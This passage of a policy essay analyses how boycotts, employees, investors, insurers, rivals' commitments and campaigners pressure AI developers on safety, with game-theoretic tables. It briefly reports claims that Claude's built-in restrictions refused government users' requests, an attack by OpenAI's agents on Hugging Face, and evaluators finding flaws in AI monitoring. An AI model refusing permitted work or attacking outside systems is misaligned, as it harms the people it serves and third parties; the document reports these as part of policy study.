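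The Pentagon had its own reason to agree to the added language, which helped it argue that Anthropic had been unreasonable. A Pentagon official told Axios that the language proved the fight with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The department might well have refused if critics had demanded a stricter limit on weapons, and the clause on weapons did not change.

I think critics and staff determined what the revision said, while the boycott and press coverage made the revision urgent. The boycott did not get OpenAI to give up the contract. The Intercept found that the company's "muddled messaging" (2026) after the revision only raised more questions about what it would do for the government.

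Research on earlier boycotts supports the view that publicity deserves much of the credit. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, the sociologist Brayden King (2008) studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received more media attention, and when their reputation or sales had already been declining. OpenAI fits this description. The press covered the boycott heavily, and Fortune (2026) reported in early February that rivals had been gaining on ChatGPT for months.

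A concession may also be mostly for show. In *Keeping up Appearances* (2013), McDonnell and King examined 221 boycotts and found that targeted companies publicised more of their good works afterwards, especially when the boycott had drawn a lot of media attention. Companies apparently do this to dilute bad publicity, whether or not they change the practice that provoked the boycott. OpenAI went further and changed some contract language. But most users can't check how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network, so they have to trust OpenAI and the department to follow the new terms.

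### A government customer pushing the other way

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions that many users rewarded. It also pressed Anthropic through companies that used Claude, asking defence contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. The method is familiar from private politics, where the Rainforest Action Network had pressed Boise Cascade through the companies that bought its wood. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a court that business partners were reconsidering their contracts.

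Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. Anthropic had a legal interest in showing harm, but if its estimate is even roughly right, the loss was many times the value of the original contract. Extra subscriptions offset some of the loss, but only Anthropic knows how much.

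The Pentagon also questioned Anthropic's reliability. A government lawyer told the California court that the company might manipulate its software if it disagreed with a military operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A military that depends on a supplier's software has reason to worry about refusals during an operation, even if it doesn't plan to spy on anyone.

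The designation had not ended by late November 2026. Hegseth made it formal on March 3 under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on March 26 and ruled it unlawful on August 27. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that invoking national security does not entitle the government to "punish and retaliate against government critics", and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after supposedly finding it dangerous. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" (Fortune, 2026).

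The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

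The two rulings rest on different definitions of supply chain risk. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

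In practice Anthropic needed to win both cases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in November that contractors that use Claude on military work still face legal risk and disruption. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

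If the appeals ruling stands, a US government department will have a strong legal basis for excluding a developer, and limiting its contractors' use of the developer's products, because the developer won't drop a safety restriction. Campaigners who ask a company to refuse government work would then be asking it to risk much more than one contract. OpenAI opposed the designation, and Altman pressed the Pentagon to offer Anthropic the same terms. That would have protected OpenAI too if it ever refused a demand, though I don't know whether that was his reason.

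### Why employees have leverage

A frontier developer can replace a lost subscriber more easily than it can replace an experienced researcher. Researchers are scarce, and those who leave can take their skills to a rival. Researchers also know things that customers don't, such as whether the company skipped a test or overruled its safety team.

Employees can therefore make lapses easier to detect and more damaging to the developer. In the earlier reputation model, if staff who can speak freely raise the yearly chance of detection from 5% to 20%, the most a patient developer will pay for a safe practice rises from 3.1 to 6.4. This also gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to stop staff from speaking.

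In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. For many of them, that equity was worth more than everything else they owned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the promise.

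This campaign was easy to win because the documents proved what OpenAI had done, the demand was specific, and meeting it delayed no product. Current staff and recruits also had a personal interest, since the same terms could one day apply to them. The outcome is consistent with Chatterji and Toffel's finding that companies respond more to a poor rating when improvement costs little.

Resignations over more expensive matters have a weaker record. In the same month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups, and Leike joined Anthropic. His resignation informed outsiders and gave a rival an experienced researcher, but it left OpenAI with one fewer senior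 person arguing for the work.

Open letters let staff apply pressure without leaving. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed one during the Pentagon dispute, according to Townhall. Employees of both companies also filed a brief in the Washington court supporting Anthropic, their employers' direct competitor. This unusual step made it harder for either company to present Anthropic's limits as one firm's oddity. OpenAI still took the contract, but the letter may have contributed to the revision three days later, when Altman needed to reassure his own staff.

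In July 2026 another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", addressed the speed of AI development itself. Amodei gave his September essay nearly the same title, and Altman endorsed slowing down soon afterwards. The timing suggests that staff helped to put the subject on executives' agenda, but the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that summer explains their interest at least as well. A company also gives up much less when an executive endorses a slowdown than when it delays a model.

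Employees have also used their leverage to get a chief executive reinstated. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

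The OpenAI employees' campaign succeeded unusually quickly and completely. Their threat to leave was credible because nearly all of them made it together and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered them jobs. The board risked losing the staff and, with them, most of what made OpenAI valuable. A single dissatisfied safety researcher cannot make a comparable threat.

But OpenAI's employees used their power to overrule a non-profit board whose legal duty was to put its mission ahead of profit. Many of them sincerely supported Altman. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Staff who own shares lose money if caution lowers the company's value, so employees can have reasons to oppose costly precautions as well as reasons to expose lapses. Outsiders who hope that employees will restrain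 a developer need to know what those employees want and whether they own shares in it.

### Investors and the price of capital

When a company lists its shares publicly, it takes on investors who weren't there when it set its priorities, and it has to disclose more. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business and its significant legal proceedings, and must then file regular reports. Investors can sue over material statements that are false or misleading, and a developer has more to lose from a false statement in a prospectus than from one in a blog post.

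These rules protect investors, however, so they require companies to disclose what could affect the value of their shares. That clearly includes a lawsuit or the loss of a major customer, but it may not include a shortened safety test if the company thinks that any harm would fall on other people or is very unlikely. A company can also satisfy much of the requirement with general warnings that its models might cause harm, and investors learn little from these about whether it is more careful than its rivals.

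Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul. The Pentagon dispute was then about nine months old and unresolved, so investors were evidently willing to put that much into a company that had defied its own government over safety limits. This doesn't show whether the refusal raised or lowered Anthropic's cost of capital, because we can't observe what investors would have paid if it had signed the Pentagon's terms.

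The first two days of trading may seem to offer a test. The shares were priced at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said on television that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks". Before the market opened that day, the shares traded at around $87.63, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

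Michael's remarks may not have caused that fall of almost 10%. The price had already dropped 13% from its opening level on the first day, before he spoke. He was also repeating a position he had stated publicly in September, and investors had known about the appeals ruling for eight weeks. Newly listed shares often swing widely for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct.

Better evidence would come from comparing several developers over time, for example by checking whether their borrowing costs or share prices respond to safety incidents, controlling for other news. Such a comparison isn't yet possible because so few developers are publicly traded as independent companies, and Google's and Meta's share prices depend mostly on advertising.

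### Insurers

Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more, but so far they have mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI in general. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities arising from AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its proposed exclusions.

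A blanket exclusion gives a developer no reason to be careful, since it applies equally to the best and worst companies. It does reduce moral hazard, because companies bear more of their own losses. To reward good practice, an insurer would have to base the price of cover on it, and no frontier developer has publicly shown that its safety record lowered its premium. Trout doubts that the market will provide such cover for catastrophic risks without a legal mandate, and that doubt still looks justified.

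## When one developer's commitment moves its rivals

Customers, employees and investors usually judge a developer against its rivals, so when one developer adopts a better practice, they may start to expect it of the others, even if nobody campaigns for it. Anthropic cites this effect, called the "race to the top", as part of its reason for building frontier models. Safety frameworks are the best test of it so far because their publication dates are known. The frameworks spread, but slowly and with help from governments. Several companies later weakened the most demanding promise in their frameworks, in some cases by making it depend on what competitors do.

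### How a practice spreads

When one developer adopts a practice, such as publishing a safety framework, rivals that haven't done so look worse to outsiders and may lose recruits, customers or goodwill among officials. Some rivals copy the practice because doing so hurts them less than looking worse would. Each one that does makes the holdouts more conspicuous, until outsiders expect the practice from everyone. By then the first developer no longer stands out, so it has to improve again if it wants to keep its advantage.

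Suppose a company without the practice loses 1.5 for every other company that has it. A leader has already adopted it, and four rivals decide in turn whether to do the same.

| Rival | Cost of the practice | Companies that already have it | Loss from going without it | Adopts it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | Yes |
| D | 8 | 4 | 6 | No |

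The outcome can depend on a single company in the middle. If B's cost of adopting the practice were 5 instead of 2.5, B would refuse. C would then refuse too, because it would lose only 3 by not adopting it.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. When it announced the third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the first would encourage other companies to introduce similar policies, which might then become voluntary standards or inform laws.

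Rivals will care about a company's example only if it is a serious competitor. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better practice. thezvi believes that even the best current practice is far from adequate, and if so, the improvement in practice does not make up for the added racing. thezvi also notes Amodei's admission that a company can lead on safety from second place, which weakens the case for trying to have the most capable model.

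Others think competition improves safety even if no developer sets an example. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. The argument is more plausible for faults that annoy customers than for promises to delay releasing a model.

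### Who copied the first safety framework

| Developer | First safety framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 17 |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | More than 32 |

Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That description is fair for OpenAI but generous for Google DeepMind. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, notes that Meta took 17 months and concludes that the race to the top, if there is one, is slow.

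The practice eventually spread well beyond Anthropic's closest rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, including smaller developers such as Cohere and South Korea's Naver.

Anthropic was first, but that doesn't prove it caused the others to follow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI could have taken the idea from METR. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that companies facing the same regulatory pressure might have converged on similar frameworks anyway.

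Government pressure probably explains Meta's timing better than Anthropic's example does. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published on February 3, about a week before the deadline. A forum post at the time, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, correctly predicted that several more companies would publish within days.

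But the Seoul commitments can't explain OpenAI's framework, which came out five months before the summit. The companies that signed them also promised much the same kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. Anthropic may therefore have influenced Meta indirectly, by showing governments something they could ask every company to do. Mistral and Z.ai still hadn't kept their promises to governments by mid-2026, so such a promise wasn't always enough to make a company act.

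Companies can also copy a rival's framework without adopting the caution behind it. Under Meta's first framework, a model crossed a danger threshold only if it had all the capabilities needed to carry out a threat, so a model that helped with one important step might not count. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised this definition as too narrow and pointed out that US law did not require Meta to follow the framework. Outsiders can easily see whether a framework exists, but must read it closely to judge whether it would ever stop a release.

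### When the leader retreats

The same pressure can work in reverse. In the example with four rivals, suppose the leader drops the practice. C would then save 4 by dropping it too and lose only 3, because only A and B would still have it. Once C has dropped it, B would save 2.5 and lose 1.5 by doing the same. A would then look no worse than its rivals without the practice, so it drops it as well.

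The promise to pause may be a real case of this. The table compares early versions of it with what replaced or qualified them.

| Developer | Early promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards aren't ready (2023) | Delay only under conditions that depend on competitors (2026) |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" despite safeguards (2023) | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (2025) |
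| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards aren't ready (2024) | Adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones (2025) |
| Meta | Stop developing a model if it can't reduce a "critical" risk (2025) | Weakened or voided by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |

OpenAI's condition has some protections, since the company says it would confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment before relaxing anything.

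The new conditions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic makes three promises:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
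- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it does.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't require a delay in a close race where even one competitor is careless, or is careful but can't prove it, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic would still have to publish its reasoning if it went ahead on the grounds that its models added little to the risk from other developers' models. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, would also have to approve the risk report.

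Under conditions of this kind, one company's retreat can release the others from their commitments. If three companies each promise to pause if the other two would, and one withdraws, the other two can continue without breaking their word. Each company also decides for itself whether its rivals are careful enough, often with little information. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't know whether a condition applies and will have to use its judgment.

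It is harder to show that retreats have spread this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their conditions in 2025, before Anthropic's change, and all three companies faced stronger competition and little prospect of federal law. But PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

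Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Careful developers would also lose the ability to do safety research on the latest models. The company says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Formal models give conflicting results on this argument. Polborn's model supports Anthropic's position, because in it, extra caution by an already careful developer doesn't restrain the others. The 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that weakening a credible commitment gives up a chance to slow everyone. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can also make the argument, so outsiders can't tell whether a company is right from the fact that it does.

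Anthropic gives two other reasons. The first is that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. The second is that one company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged. It cites a RAND report which concluded that security against the most capable state attackers isn't currently possible, and that achieving it will probably require help from national security agencies.

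Critics can accept all this and still object to the reversal. One argument in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that Anthropic was right to abandon its old, unworkable policy, but outsiders should still hold companies accountable for broken promises. Otherwise companies could gain from making promises they can't keep.

People also dispute how much of a promise Anthropic broke. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider points out that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones, but concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was binding. Much of the policy's reputational value came from that impression, so recruits and customers who relied on it had some reason to feel misled.

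### Matching as an assurance game

A conditional promise can work well when each company is willing to take care as long as the others do. Suppose two companies have promised to follow a costly safe practice. The table gives the first company's payoffs, using the illustrative numbers from the earlier account of cooperation after outsiders penalise a company that looks worse than its rival.

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
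|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its promise | 8 | 2 |
| Company breaks its promise | 7 | 4 |

This is an assurance game. Each company does best by keeping its promise if the other does, and by breaking it if the other doesn't. The situation is stable whether both keep their promises or both break them, but both companies prefer the outcome in which they keep them.

If the payoff for breaking a promise while the rival kept its own were 10 instead of 7, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own. Outsiders would have to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a penalty. In an assurance game, they may only need to help each company trust the other.

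A company may still need a lot of trust in its rivals. As before, with one rival, it has to think that rival more than two-thirds likely to take care. If it has four rivals and a single careless one is enough to spoil the arrangement, it has to be about 90% confident in each, assuming they decide independently.

Monitoring can reduce this requirement a great deal. Suppose each company would discover a rival's broken promise after a quarter of the period and respond by breaking its own. If only one company cheats from the start, the other now gets 3.5 instead of 2, because it is exposed for less time, and the cheater gets 4.75 instead of 7. Keeping the promise is now worthwhile if the rival is more than 13% likely to keep its own.

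Quick detection can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If cheating is initially worth 10, its value falls to 5.5 once the rival can respond, which is less than the 8 from mutual good faith. The threshold is then about 17%. This assumes that a company can't use the first quarter to build a lead its rival never makes up, but an unsafe company could do that in the race Han and colleagues studied.

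### The promises of September 2026

Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 gave monitoring a similar role. He proposed that companies first let embedded evaluators check whether they follow their own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei expected voluntary agreements to work better if permanent evaluators made them verifiable, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

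Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone else did, and Altman matched the commitment the same day. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. It also reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

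Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. These reactions were discouraging for a company that would slow down only if its main rivals did.

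The promise about evaluators was easier to carry out. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early talks with several other organisations. This is Anthropic's own account, and METR's published findings will be a better guide to how much access its team has.

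AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, offers an independent standard. Under this standard, companies should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and their pay shouldn't depend on what they find. Anthropic meets the first of these conditions, but Accenture's other business with the company conflicts with the letter's independence requirement.

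OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI accompanied on site. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators couldn't disclose what it had redacted on their own.

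The agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16 are better in some ways. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

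The other three agreements are narrower. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in a single large training run, though it proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which was the main job Amodei had given evaluators.

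Companies may have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access, since evaluators could pass trade secrets to rivals. But OpenAI's staff may also have become more reluctant to talk to outsiders. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

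A rival's commitment seems to have influenced OpenAI, though by December OpenAI had changed much less than Altman promised. It publicly matched the promise of "employee-like access" in one day, but negotiating that access took more than two months. Anthropic's plan would have been more vulnerable if its promise had been conditional on OpenAI's, because each company could then have used the other's delay as an excuse.

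### What competition law allows

Rivals can match a developer's promises about evaluators more easily than its limits on the pace of development, partly because competitors may break the law by agreeing on such limits. Amodei described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and needing government support.

The main US law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026) warns in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a court could see a coordinated pause as a restriction on output, one of the classic offences under the Act. The pause might prevent a catastrophe, but rivals would still be agreeing to keep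 a product off the market.

A violation requires an agreement, so a company that pauses by itself takes much less legal risk. Felstead gives the example of OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI and to start assisting it. Just stopping could be a unilateral act, but assisting would probably require the rival's consent, which starts to look like an agreement. By the same reasoning, a company that publicly adopts evaluators and lets others copy it takes little legal risk. An offer to slow down if a rival does too is riskier, even though the assurance game suggests it could be more effective.

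Companies may also avoid collaboration that courts would probably allow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes possible forms of collaboration, including joint safety tests, reports of near misses and shared computing power for safety work. It argues that the mere possibility of an investigation can deter companies from working together. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that had already been released, possibly for this reason.

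In December 2024, US antitrust authorities withdrew their guidelines on which collaborations between competitors were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, calling them outdated. Felstead suggests replacing them with guidelines that cover AI safety. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance. A pause would probably need more than guidance, because the existing law that protects joint research excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead wants Congress to allow such restrictions for specific safety problems, for a limited time and under review.

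The suspicion behind these laws is still reasonable, because a pause agreed by the leading developers could protect them from newcomers and keep prices high. Felstead doesn't propose exempting AI companies from scrutiny. A public process with a time limit would help to show whether an agreement was really about safety.

### Why a race to the top needs a legal floor

Even if rivals could coordinate freely, some might not want to. Adler notes that a race to the top creates pressure to be safer but does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Some risks require that assurance, because one careless developer could cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. He therefore argues that the law has to set a minimum standard for everyone, and says that, to his knowledge, Anthropic has never claimed that a race to the top is sufficient.

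A legal minimum can also protect the progress that companies make voluntarily. In the example with four rivals, D never adopted the practice because it cost 8 and going without it cost only 6. A fine of slightly more than 2 would persuade D to adopt it. The same fine would prevent a collapse if the leader dropped the practice. D would then give it up again, but A, B and C would keep it.

Anthropic now takes a similar position. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also says in its own policy that outside governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Such rules could burden its rivals as well as itself, so its support doesn't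 settle whether they would be good.

Voluntary action might make such a law less likely. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled companies that improve their conduct just enough to make campaigning for regulation not worthwhile. Suppose an industry does 10 units of harm to the public. A law would reduce the harm to 4, but campaigning for it would cost the public 2. If the companies voluntarily reduce the harm to 6, a law would remove only 2 more units, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the public has no reason to campaign.

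The companies avoid a stricter law and spend less on compliance, while the public bears a cost of 6 in either case. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which is evidence that the threat of regulation motivates companies.

This reassuring result holds only if the voluntary improvement is real and lasting. If the harm appears to have fallen to 6 but is really 9, the public would have been better off with the law. If the companies abandon the improvement once politicians lose interest, the harm returns to 10 and the public has to start campaigning again. The weakened pause pledges show that this can happen with AI. The public may also undervalue a law that mainly prevents rare disasters or protects people in other countries, and companies could then prevent it with a very small voluntary improvement.

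Safety frameworks seem to have made regulation easier to introduce. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could see from existing frameworks that this was feasible, and companies that already had one had less reason to resist.

These laws make it harder for developers to abandon their frameworks, but developers can still change what the frameworks say. Under SB 53, a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, but it can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic addresses such requirements in a separate compliance framework, so some of its more ambitious promises may remain voluntary.

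## Choosing a target and setting rewards and penalties

Where the law lets developers weaken their own promises, campaigners can still try to penalize them for it. They have to decide which company to press, what to ask of it and how to respond to its answer. If they treat a company that improves as badly as one that doesn't, they give it no reason to improve.

### A campaign as an offer

In Baron and Diermeier's model, the campaigner picks a target and announces its demand, reward and threatened harm. The company accepts or refuses, and the campaigner then does what it announced. A company that cares only about profit accepts when

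cost of the change ≤ reward + harm.

Suppose a campaigner demands a change that would cost a company 5. The campaigner's praise is worth 2 to the company, and its attacks would do 4 of damage. The company loses 3 by accepting and 4 by refusing, so it accepts. Being targeted leaves it worse off either way, which is why Baron and Diermeier compare campaigning to extortion.

The threat depends on the company expecting the attacks to stop once it complies. Suppose complying costs the company 3 and the attacks would cost it 4. If the company sees a 50% chance that the attacks will continue anyway, complying costs it 5 on average, so it refuses. A campaigner with that reputation would have to threaten at least 6 of damage to win the same concession, while one that reliably stops would need to threaten only 3.

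The same problem can discourage companies from improving before anyone targets them, because they may expect campaigners to treat any improvement as the starting point for a larger demand. A company also has more reason to fight a campaign if it thinks the campaigner will demand as much as possible after winning. In the model, a responsive company gives in at once if the campaigner can commit not to exploit a victory.

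Campaigners can earn this trust because they usually run many campaigns, while each company faces only a few. They also need enough money to make the threat believable. The Rainforest Action Network expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. But one group can't make promises for another. After Starbucks accommodated moderate groups, more radical ones targeted it.

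Baron treats maintaining an agreement as part of private politics, and maintaining one can take as much work as winning it. Citigroup agreed to send the Rainforest Action Network confidential data every quarter. Each side also promised to warn the other before criticising it or departing from the agreed policy. The network wanted legally enforceable agreements, but no target had accepted one by 2005, so its main sanction was to resume the campaign.

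### Leader, laggard or household name

Baron and Diermeier work through an example of how a company's willingness to give in affects the campaign against it. The table applies their formulas to two companies that differ only in this willingness, with every cost and value in the model set to 1.

| Chance that the company gives in | Size of the demand | Reward | Harm threatened | Campaigner's expected gain |
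|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The more responsive company faces a larger demand and a harsher threat. Threatening it takes few resources, because the campaigner has to spend them on an attack only if the company refuses. The less responsive company would be an equally good target only if its improvement mattered twice as much to the campaigner.

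This gives campaigners a reason to target the leader in safety practice, which may care about the issue and has an image to protect. A study of Starbucks cited by Baron and Diermeier concluded that truly responsible companies are more likely to be attacked than others. Companies can respond by building a reputation for stubbornness, which they do by fighting lawsuits and opposing regulation. A campaign against a leader can therefore make other companies behave worse.

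The case for targeting the laggard is strongest when one careless developer can cause a disaster no matter how careful the others are. In Polborn's model, restraining the most reckless player is the only way to make everyone safer. But a laggard may have few customers who care about its conduct, or no customers to lose. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without paying its developer anything.

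Campaigners can most easily hurt a company that sells a well-known product to the public. The animal rights group PETA succeeded in its campaigns against animal testing by cosmetics firms but failed against drug companies, whose products are much harder to give up. OpenAI is the AI developer most obviously exposed to consumers, and QuitGPT chose it partly for that reason. A developer that sells mainly to businesses is easier to reach through its customers, as Boise Cascade was.

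Campaigners combine these considerations. When the Rainforest Action Network wanted an American carmaker to act on climate change, it chose Ford, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford sold most of its cars under one prominent brand, while General Motors had many. Ford's chief executive had spoken up for the environment, and the company had just abandoned a promise to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles. Ford also had the lowest average fuel economy of the American carmakers, and other groups were already pressing it.

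Baron (2003) advises activists to ask both whether a company causes harm and whether it has an image they can exploit. The second question is easier to answer for AI companies, so campaigners may consider only that one and put the most pressure on the best-known developer, even if another developer has a more dangerous practice.

A campaigner with the resources for only one campaign can still influence several companies by delaying its choice of target. It could announce, for example, that in six months it will target whichever developer has the weakest protection for whistleblowers. Each company then has a reason to improve enough to avoid coming last. Baron and Diermeier show that this competition can change companies that are never targeted. But companies can avoid this competition by agreeing on a common standard. The American timber industry set up such a scheme, the Sustainable Forestry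 Initiative, and over 90% of the industry's members joined.

### What cage-free campaigns achieved

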